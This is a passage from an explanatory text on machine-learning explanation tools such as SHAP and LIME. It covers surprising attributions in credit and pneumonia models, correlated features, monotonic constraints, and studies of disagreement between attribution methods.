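The worry about other patterns was justified. Caruana (2022) reports in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a more recent readable model of pneumonia risk also learned that a history of chest pain or heart disease lowers the risk. He considers the model good for a health insurer, which needs to predict how patients fare under the care they normally get, but in need of correction before a doctor uses it to choose that care.

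### Finding the cause

"Problems" and asthma would look equally odd in a chart of feature attributions, but a team should keep "problems" and must not act on asthma. Three other causes are common, and each needs a different check.

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the data | The average age, 38, in place of missing ages | Count how often each value occurs, plot outcomes against it, and retrain with missing values marked |
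| True in the records, misleading for the decision | Asthma and pneumonia | Ask what people did about these cases before the outcome, and compare cases that had the same treatment |
| True, but new to the reader | "Problems" in good reviews | Read some cases, test the pattern on new data, and see whether the model gets worse without the feature |
| Correlated features | More loans and lower risk, worked out below | Look at the feature by itself, and compute the attribution with and without the correlation |
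| Error in the attribution | LIME scores that change from run to run | Repeat with other random seeds and more samples |

The quickest first step is to change the feature for one case and run the model again. If the output moves in the surprising direction, the attribution reflects the model's actual behavior, and the team can turn to the data. If it doesn't, the attribution may be wrong, or it may be an average over other combinations of features, like the 14 in the toy loan model. A surprise may also fit several rows. The bank's finding that a personal loan without a credit card counted against a customer could have had almost any of these causes.

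Data faults can be hard to spot even when you inspect the data. *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring* (Wang, Lesner and colleagues, 2020) describes one at Intuit, an accounting software company that lends to small businesses. An important feature was missing for 84.7% of loans, and the missing values appeared as zeros. About 7% of the loans with missing values went bad. Among loans with a real value, 62% went bad at the lowest values and 17% at the highest, so higher values meant lower risk. But any real value looked risky compared with the zeros, so a model can learn the relationship backwards, and SHAP will accurately show the reversed direction. The remedy is to add a separate feature that records whether the value is missing.

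### When more loans seem to lower the risk

Correlated features can reverse the sign of an attribution even when the data, the model and the calculation are all in order. Suppose a model scores risk as

$$f(x,y)=3x-y$$

where *x* is a borrower's total borrowing and *y* is the number of loans. Both are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. People with more loans usually owe more, and the correlation is 0.8. Assume also that the averages follow a straight line: for people with total borrowing *x*, the average number of loans is 0.8*x*, and for people with *y* loans, the average total borrowing is 0.8*y*.

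A borrower with *x* = *y* = 1 has a score of 3 − 1 = 2. The average score is 0, so SHAP splits 2 points between the features. The split depends on how the analyst fills in the unknown feature when averaging the model's output. One approach treats the features as independent and gives the unknown one its overall average of 0. The other accounts for the correlation and uses the average among borrowers with the same known feature value.

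| What is known about her | Features treated as independent | Correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Total borrowing | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 |
| Number of loans | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2.4 − 1 = 1.4 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

As in the toy loan model, each feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two orders. With independent features, total borrowing adds 3 in either position and the number of loans adds −1. With the correlation, total borrowing adds 2.2 when it comes first and 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 when it comes second, which averages 1.4. The number of loans adds 1.4 when it comes first and 2 − 2.2 = −0.2 when it comes second, which averages 0.6.

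A data scientist who treats the features as independent will report +3 and −1, and one who respects the correlation will report +1.4 and +0.6. Both pairs add up to 2, but her loans lower her risk in the first report and raise it in the second. A credit analyst would probably reject the first, because in his experience people with many loans are riskier. He is right about that, since the predicted risk rises by 1.4 for each standard deviation in the number of loans when that feature is considered alone.

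The −1 is also right, because among people who owe the same total, those with more and smaller loans get a lower score. If the borrower repaid one loan by enlarging another, her total would stay the same and her score would go up. The 1.4 comes from comparing people with more loans to people with fewer, who usually also owe less.

Respecting the correlation gives signs closer to the analyst's experience, but it can also give nonzero values to features the model ignores. If the model were 3*x* and ignored the number of loans, the number of loans would still get a value of 1.2, because it carries information about total borrowing. This would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the model used a certain feature. Treating the features as independent avoids this, but it means running the model on unlikely borrowers, such as people with a very large total and hardly any loans, where it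 may have had little data to learn from.

### Attributions taken as facts about the world

The analyst in this example is comparing a statement about the model with his knowledge of borrowers. Researchers often make the reverse mistake and treat attributions as evidence about the world. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% treated the results as evidence about the data themselves, for example by saying that a feature with positive SHAP values promotes the outcome. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals and just over half among the rest. One paper recommended machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

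To find out how risky this is, the researchers needed data for which they knew the truth. They wrote formulas that turned features into outcomes and generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of features, the strength of the correlations, and the number of curved effects and interactions. They trained several kinds of model on each dataset, kept the best one and explained it with SHAP and LIME. Then they ran two tests on the most important features:

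- *Direction.* They raised or lowered one feature with the others fixed, and checked whether the explanation implied the same direction of change as the true formula.
- *Strength.* They compared the explanation's ranking of the features by importance with the ranking for the true formula, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

Both tools did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. But on the worst datasets, LIME got the direction right only about half the time, and SHAP's ranking had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true one. A researcher with real data has no formula to compare against, so they cannot easily tell whether their dataset is one of these.

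SHAP's direction score, which runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.1 higher for each extra 5 percentage points of model accuracy. But accuracy was not enough, because very different models can predict equally well. The researchers call this the Rashomon effect, a term that the statistician Leo Breiman applied to models in 2001. Among the ten best models for one dataset, all within 3 percentage points of one another in accuracy, one feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another. Of the data properties the researchers varied, correlation between features did the most harm, probably because a model can use one of two correlated features in place of the other.

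This also suggests checking whether equally accurate models produce the same ranking, because a ranking they share is more likely to be true. Agreement between the models' SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with the strength score, and the correlation for LIME was 0.70. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues present this as a practical test of reliability, but it works much better for rankings than for directions, where the correlations were only 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME. The surprising result that more loans lower the risk is about direction, so agreement among models would be weak evidence for it. Averaging the explanations of ten good models helped a little but did not remove the bad cases.

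Unlike in real data, the simulated outcomes depended only on the recorded features, so an unrecorded factor such as intensive care could not affect them. The direction test also reflects one view of what an explanation should show, because it holds the other features fixed. In the loan example, −1 would pass the test. The values that respect the correlation would fail, because the value for loans rises with the number of loans while the true score falls. That failure would not matter to someone asking whether heavily indebted people tend to have many loans.

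The researchers recommend using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. As an example, they describe a study of restaurant survival that used SHAP to pick out promising features and then estimated their effects with a method designed for causal questions.

### Forcing a model to move in the expected direction

Lenders often constrain a model in advance to prevent surprising explanations, instead of investigating them afterward. A monotonic constraint is a rule that a model's output may only rise, or only fall, as a given feature increases with the others fixed. A lender can require, for example, that a higher income never raises the predicted risk. In a boosted-tree model, training rejects any split that would break the rule. Such constraints were already standard practice for scorecards, and they make it easier to write a refusal notice that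 the lender can defend.

A monotonicity constraint reduces predictive performance surprisingly little if its direction is right. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained boosted-tree models with and without constraints on five public credit datasets, using three software libraries. He measured the loss in AUC, the probability that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random non-defaulter. He also deliberately constrained one library's models in the wrong direction.

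| Dataset | Training cases | Features constrained | AUC lost, expected direction | AUC lost, wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | about 4% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 2.5% |

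When the constraints followed the expected directions, the largest loss was 2.9%, which would lower an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.78. At Intuit, constraints raised the AUC by about 3%. Wang and colleagues at Intuit suspect that the constraints stopped the model from learning noise, which is plausible because bank transaction data are messy.

The Polish data are the exception. The constraints also made the predicted probabilities there about 13% worse on a standard measure of error, which matters to a lender that uses them to set prices or reserves. Constraining the features in the wrong direction was not much worse than constraining them in the expected direction. Koklev attributes the worse results to constraining many features with only a moderate amount of data. Correlation may also have played a part, because the model has 41 related financial ratios, and the sign expected for one ratio by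 itself may be wrong once the others are held fixed, as happens with the number of loans.

In the loan example, a lender would naturally require that having more loans never lower the risk score. The closest linear score that meets this requirement is 2.2*x*, which ignores the number of loans but still accounts for 93% of the variation in the original score. However, it no longer distinguishes someone with average total borrowing and many small loans, who used to score −1, from someone with the same total in a few large loans, who used to score +1. Both now score 0. If the original pattern was true, the new score overstates the first person's risk and understates the second's, so the first person pays for some of the second's risk.

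Something similar seems to happen with real borrowers. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on Lending Club data and found that constraints pushed everyone's predicted risk towards the average. Predicted risk fell more for people who defaulted than for people who repaid, which made the constrained model less accurate. They conclude that the constraints should not in principle harm people's access to credit. But it isn't clear that borrowers benefit from getting a loan they then default on.

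A constraint removes a surprising result without finding its cause. If missing values recorded as zeros have reversed a feature's apparent effect, as happened at Intuit, and the lender picks the constraint's direction from the data, it will lock in a serious mistake. A constraint would not have made the pneumonia model safe either. It could have stopped asthma from lowering the predicted risk, but at best the model would then have treated asthma as irrelevant. The records did not show how asthma patients fared without intensive care, so the model could not learn how much danger they were in.

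### Should people reject explanations that surprise them?

There is a good case for distrusting an explanation that contradicts what experts expect, because they know things that are not in the data. Anyone who had treated asthma patients would have been alarmed by a model's rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, however well it fitted the records. Long experience in lending is also evidence, and it is often a better guide than a conflicting pattern from a few thousand cases. Even if a model did refuse an applicant because she had too few loans, telling her so would encourage her to take out another.

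But a team that accepts only the explanations it expected learns nothing from them, and it can end up rejecting useful features. The participants who judged the review words without help were wrong about the direction of half the words, and every one of those words was improving the model.

Equally accurate models can have different explanations, which is known as the Rashomon effect. A team that retrains whenever a chart looks odd will therefore probably end up with a chart that looks right. This makes the policy worse than uninformative, because the experts will see their views confirmed when the team only retrained until the chart matched those views. It is reasonable to prefer the more sensible of two equally accurate models, and a monotonic constraint is a transparent way to do that, but it is not reasonable to then present the model's explanation as independent support for the experts.

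Explaining away a surprising result is no better than rejecting it, because both responses judge the result by how plausible it feels. The data scientists who saw a spike at age 38 and decided that it made sense did not check whether it was an error. Faulty results can also feel plausible, so a team that investigates only the surprises will miss some errors. The team could write down the direction of effect it expects for each feature before anyone opens a chart, then investigate every mismatch and a random sample of the matches.

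How much caution is needed during the investigation depends on the decision. A shop can keep sorting reviews while someone looks into the word "problems", but a hospital should not send anyone home based on an unexplained rule. The asthma rule was worth investigating because it reflected good results from the treatment those patients had been getting, which a team that simply deleted the rule would have missed.

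## Two tools that explain the same prediction differently

A data scientist who doubts a SHAP chart can run LIME on the same prediction to see whether it gives the same reasons, and often it doesn't. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always ran more than one tool on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The researchers recruited the interviewees through the companies' explainability groups, so other data scientists probably compare tools less often.

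The interviewees worried when the tools put different features at the top (21 of 25 people), showed a feature pushing the prediction in opposite directions (19), or ranked the top features in a different order (18). One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and would have trusted the model only on the basis of the first. Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. The interviewees did not mind differences in the scores, since 24 thought that scores from different tools were not comparable.

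### Measuring disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose two tools explain the same loan refusal. A plus sign means the feature raised the applicant's risk, and a minus sign means it lowered the risk.

| Rank | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments (+) | Missed payments (+) |
| 2 | Card balance (+) | Savings (−) |
| 3 | Income (−) | Income (+) |
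| 4 | Time in job (+) | Card balance (+) |
| 5 | Savings (−) | Time in job (+) |

The first four measures look only at the top of each list, here the top four features. The last two compare the whole order.

| Measure | What it counts | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features that appear in both top fours | 3 of 4 |
| Rank agreement | Those in the same position | 2 of 4 (missed payments, income) |
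| Sign agreement | Those with the same direction | 2 of 4 (missed payments, card balance) |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same position and direction | 1 of 4 (missed payments) |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features that both tools put in the same order | 6 of 10 |

The researchers count a result below 75%, or a rank correlation below 0.5, as a real disagreement. By that standard, the two tools agree only about which features matter.

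Feature agreement is a lenient measure when the lists being compared contain most of the features. In one of their main comparisons, Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features, so two random lists would share 71% of their features on average.

### What the comparison found

The researchers compared six tools. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, run the model on many altered copies of the case. The other four need the gradient, the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. Vanilla Gradient reports the slope, SmoothGrad averages it over slightly altered copies of the case, and Gradient × Input multiplies it by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path from a baseline to the case.

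They used four datasets:

- *COMPAS*: 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each. The models predicted whether a commercial algorithm called COMPAS had rated the defendant's risk of reoffending as high or low.
- *German Credit*: 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each.
- *AG News*: 127,600 sentences from news articles, sorted by topic.
- *ImageNet*: photographs of objects, with an existing image-recognition network.

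For the two tabular datasets about people, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a boosted-tree model. Tree models have no usable gradients, so the researchers could compare only LIME with KernelSHAP on them. The results for all 15 pairs of tools are therefore little evidence about the boosted trees that a lender might use.

For the neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of tools had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, which means the two rankings were closer to opposite than to identical. On the news sentences, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. Images produced both the highest and the lowest agreement. When LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of a picture, they shared 95% of the top features, and 82% had the same rank and direction. When the gradient tools Integrated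 Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, their rank correlation was 0.001.

On the tabular data, Vanilla Gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but the tools in one pair did not agree well with those in the other. Even a simple linear model can produce this split. Suppose each missed payment adds 2 points of risk and each £100 of debt adds 0.1, and an applicant has one missed payment and £5,000 of debt. Vanilla Gradient scores each feature by the effect of one more unit, which gives 2 and 0.1, so it ranks the missed payment first. Gradient × Input scores each feature by how much it adds to the applicant's risk, which gives 2 and 5, so it ranks the debt first.

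The tools disagreed at least as much about the neural networks as about the logistic regressions. The researchers found slightly less disagreement when they used a few measures that give partial credit for nearly matching ranks.

### How people chose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then asked 25 people to choose between charts in five pairs, each explaining the neural network's COMPAS predictions. Thirteen were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, 12 worked in industry, and about half had taken part in the earlier interviews. The researchers picked cases on which the tools disagreed and told participants to assume that the prediction of high risk was correct. In 68% of their answers, participants said that the two charts mostly or completely disagreed.

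Asked which chart they would rely on, participants answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. Otherwise they had clear favourites. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was in a conflicting pair, and Gradient × Input only 7% of the time. They gave three main reasons:

- One method was better in general (33%), because its paper was newer, its theory was more rigorous or it was known to be more stable.
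- One chart fitted their intuition better (32%), for example because it gave weight to the number of previous crimes.
- LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tabular data (23%).

People in industry relied more on a method's theory (42%, against 25% of academics), and academics more on intuition (40%, against 26%).

These rules could sometimes lead to a good choice, but they have little to do with the prediction being explained. A tool with a better theory does not help if it measures something other than what the user wants to know. Gradient tools also work on tabular data when the model is a neural network. Choosing by intuition is the riskiest rule because it favors the more plausible chart, and someone with six tools can probably find one that confirms what they already thought.

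The researchers also asked about everyday work, where 14 of the 19 people who used explanation tools and answered had encountered conflicting explanations. Seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite tool or the one with the best-documented software. Five were unsure or had no method, and two would measure how well each explanation matched the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of participants relied on ad hoc rules or were uncertain, is based on these 14 people.

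### Why two correct tools disagree

In the toy loan model, the risk is 5 + 10A + 4B + 8AB. The applicant has both a missed payment (A = 1) and a high card balance (B = 1), so her risk is 27. There are several correct ways to calculate how much each problem contributes to that risk, but hardly any of their scores match.

| Calculation | Missed payment | High balance | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
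| SHAP, against someone with neither problem | 14 | 8 | How should we divide the 22 points between her and that person? |
| SHAP, against someone with only a high balance | 18 | 0 | What separates her from that person? |
| SHAP, against a mixed group of customers | 12 | 6 | How should we divide the 18 points between her and the average customer? |
| LIME, with weights of 1, ½, ½ and ¼ | 15.3 | 9.3 | Which straight-line model best imitates this one around her? |
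| Removing one problem and running the model again | 18 | 12 | How far would her risk fall? |

Of the 100 customers in the mixed group, 60 have neither problem, 10 have only a missed payment, 20 have only a high balance and 10 have both, so their average risk is 9. SHAP compares the applicant with each of the 100 and averages the results. If the bank's customers had fewer missed payments next year, her SHAP scores would change even if she and the model stayed the same.

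LIME has no reference group, but the analyst has to choose how much weight each altered copy gets. In the calculation above, the two copies that keep the high balance, where a missed payment adds 18 points, have a combined weight of 1½. The two without it, where a missed payment adds 10, have a combined weight of ¾. The missed payment's score is therefore two-thirds of 18 plus one-third of 10, or 15.3. If all four copies count equally, the missed payment scores 14 and the high balance scores 8, the same as SHAP's scores against a clean record. If the weights are 1, 1/10, 1/10 and 1/100, the scores are 17.3 and 11.3. By changing the weights, an analyst can move the missed payment's score anywhere between 14 and 18, and the reader of the chart will probably never see which weights were used.

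*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists five such choices, including the reference group and what counts as nearby. The gap between 14 and 18 depends on these choices, but it exists only because the two problems interact in this model. Without the 8AB term, LIME would give the missed payment 10 points whatever the weights, and SHAP would give it 10 against anyone who had never missed one. An analyst who sees the gap has therefore learned something about the model, so the paper slightly overstates its case when it concludes that disagreement between tools with different settings "reflects the choices, not the model". *GRANITE* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce disagreement, traces it to interactions and to correlated features. Correlated features also caused the reversed sign for the number of loans in the previous section.

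### Disagreement and instability

SHAP and LIME usually work from random samples, so two runs of the same tool on the same case can also give different scores. Suppose an analyst estimates the applicant's Shapley values by drawing random orders in which to add her two problems. Each draw gives the missed payment either 10 or 18. With four draws, the average will typically be about 2 points away from 14, and with 100 draws about 0.4. More draws shrink this error, but they won't turn the 14 into the 18 that comes from a different reference group.

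Krishna and colleagues separated the two problems. They increased the number of samples until the scores hardly changed, or used far more samples than earlier research recommends, so random error explains little of the disagreement they found. The data scientist in an earlier section who saw LIME's results vary with the random seed was describing instability.

Scores can also change a lot when the case itself changes slightly. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, measured this by making small changes to each case, dividing the change in its SHAP values by the change in its features, and recording the largest ratio. They tested 10 datasets, using a random forest to estimate how ambiguous each case was. More ambiguous cases had less stable SHAP values in all 10, with rank correlations between 0.14 and 0.56. This is a problem for banks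 and fraud teams, which tend to send ambiguous cases to a person. The tool may not be at fault, though, because if the model's predictions change sharply around a case, a faithful explanation has to change sharply too.

Several studies cited in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) show that people can also deliberately make such tools give reassuring output for a biased model.

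### What attributions cannot settle

Even if we knew which of two conflicting tools had the right scores, those scores could fit several different models. The three models below all give the applicant a risk of 27 and a person with neither problem a risk of 5. With that person as the baseline, her SHAP values are 14 and 8 in all three.

| Model | Her risk without the missed payment | Her risk with a low balance |
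|---|---|---|
| 5 + 14A + 8B | 13 | 19 |
| 5 + 10A + 4B + 8AB | 9 | 15 |
| 5 + 18A + 12B − 8AB | 17 | 23 |

If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 20, paying down the card would get her the loan under the first two models but not under the third. She cannot tell from the SHAP values which model the lender is using.

This ambiguity underlies the impossibility result of Bilodeau and colleagues, which covers both Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Agreement between these two tools is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after a change. Two models can also behave identically around a case and still get different scores. In experiments with small neural networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output. LIME and the simpler gradient methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they use only the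 model's behavior near the case, which is what the experiments tested. On images, every method was close to guessing.

Günther and colleagues apply a stricter test. They call an explanation uninformative if a recipient who already knows the prediction can't use the explanation to rule out any of the ways the model might treat other cases. They proved that SHAP values are uninformative if she knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth, because a deep enough tree can match the SHAP values exactly and still give any predictions at all for other cases. The result also holds when she sees explanations of many cases. If she knows that the tree is shallow, the same SHAP values do rule out some possibilities. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend telling recipients how complicated the model is along with the explanation. Their test requires certainty, so a recipient who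 would settle for a good guess might still learn something from an explanation that fails it. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging.

LIME also has a limit. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), a follow-up involving two of Krishna's co-authors, proves that a simple explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood always fails in some other neighbourhood, unless a simple model could have imitated the complex one everywhere. In the loan model, the line −3 + 18A + 12B exactly matches the applicant's risk of 27, her risk of 9 without the missed payment and her risk of 15 with a low balance, but it gives a person with neither problem a risk of −3 instead of 5. Any line that came closer for that person would be less accurate for at least one of the other three cases. According to Krishna and colleagues, the follow-up recommends choosing the tool that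 imitates the model most faithfully over the range of inputs that matters to the user.

### Reducing the conflict, or withholding the explanation

*GRANITE* tries to remove the causes of disagreement. It divides the cases into regions where interactions and correlations have as little influence as possible, then explains each region separately. The loan model would split by card balance, giving a risk of 9 + 18A for people with a high balance and 5 + 10A for the rest. The tools would then agree within each group, and our applicant would learn that the missed payment adds 18 points to her risk. However, her card balance would no longer get a score, because everyone in her group has a high one. The method has in effect chosen a reference group for her, and she needs to know which one.

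No choice of tool will remove the differences between equally accurate models described in the previous section. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies models that make the same predictions, a stricter condition than equal accuracy, and traces the remaining differences in their attributions to the type of model.

Two proposals from 2025 would withhold explanations that are likely to be poor. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) train a second model, REX, to score each explanation. If the score is too low, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation and passes the case to a person. REX learns from measurements of faithfulness and stability, and from people's judgements of earlier explanations.

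The researchers first tested REX on five datasets with simulated judgements. It scored a good explanation above a poor one between 67% and 99% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. But the researchers had partly defined "good" by the same faithfulness and stability measurements that REX received, which made the task easier. They then collected five ratings from football followers for each of 1,050 explanations of a model that predicts whether a shot will be a goal. REX scored 64% there, and the best alternative 53%. That is better than chance, but a system this accurate would still withhold many good explanations and show many poor ones.

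An explanation can also be rated poor when the fault lies in the model. In the simulated tests, an explanation could lose marks for giving weight to a feature that ought not to matter, for instance on grounds of fairness, even if a biased model really does rely on that feature. Sending the case to a person is still a good outcome for the applicant, but a team that records it as a "low-quality explanation" may never fix the model. A judge trained on people's expectations would also tend to reject surprising but correct explanations, like the one for "problems" in positive reviews.

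Zhu and colleagues would withhold an explanation when the model had too little training data near the case, and tell the user so. Their example is an unusual glass sample, far from every other sample on the two features that SHAP ranked highest. This rule makes sense because a model's behaviour far from its data is mostly accidental. For other cases, they would show SHAP values when the prediction is clear and a counterfactual when it is ambiguous. Their evidence for counterfactuals is that ambiguous cases have a similar case with a different outcome, but that is nearly what ambiguous means. They did not test any of this on users. Neither proposal compares tools, so a stable explanation that passed every check could still conflict with another that also passed.

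### Is disagreement harmless if the question comes first?

One participant in the user study said that the choice between two tools depended on whether they wanted to compare the case with a baseline or to understand the model's behaviour for similar cases. On this view, 14 and 18 do not conflict, because they measure different things.

If the loan applicant asks what her risk would be without the missed payment, the lender can run the model and tell her 9, without having to choose between 12, 14, 15.3 and 18.

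The question has to be precise, however. "How much did the missed payment matter?" is too vague, because all four numbers are answers to it. The analyst also has to say compared with whom, or how large a change counts as nearby. Few participants seem to have chosen this way. Most of their reasons were about a method's reputation, their own intuition or the type of data.

It also matters that the analyst states the question before seeing the results. The reference group decided which reason came first on the applicant's refusal notice, so a lender that has already seen both results can pick the group that gives the less awkward reason. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices, which would help an auditor, especially if the team also had to record when it made each choice. It would not help the applicant, who sees only "missed payment" and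 cannot know that another reference group would have put her card balance first.

Finally, the tool has to be able to answer the question. An analyst who asks in advance whether a higher income would lower the risk still cannot rely on SHAP values for the answer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly, which can take many runs. One such test checks whether small changes to 10 features, such as 10 pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, change the output of a fairly smooth model. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would catch more than 90% of the models whose output does change, with no false alarms. That many runs is practical for a model that scores a case almost instantly, but it answers only one question about one case.

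Disagreement between tools is a smaller problem for an engineer looking for faults than for a lender explaining a refusal to a customer. The engineer can change each feature that any tool ranks highly and see how the model responds, so a conflict only gives her a few more features to test. The lender has to settle on one set of reasons.
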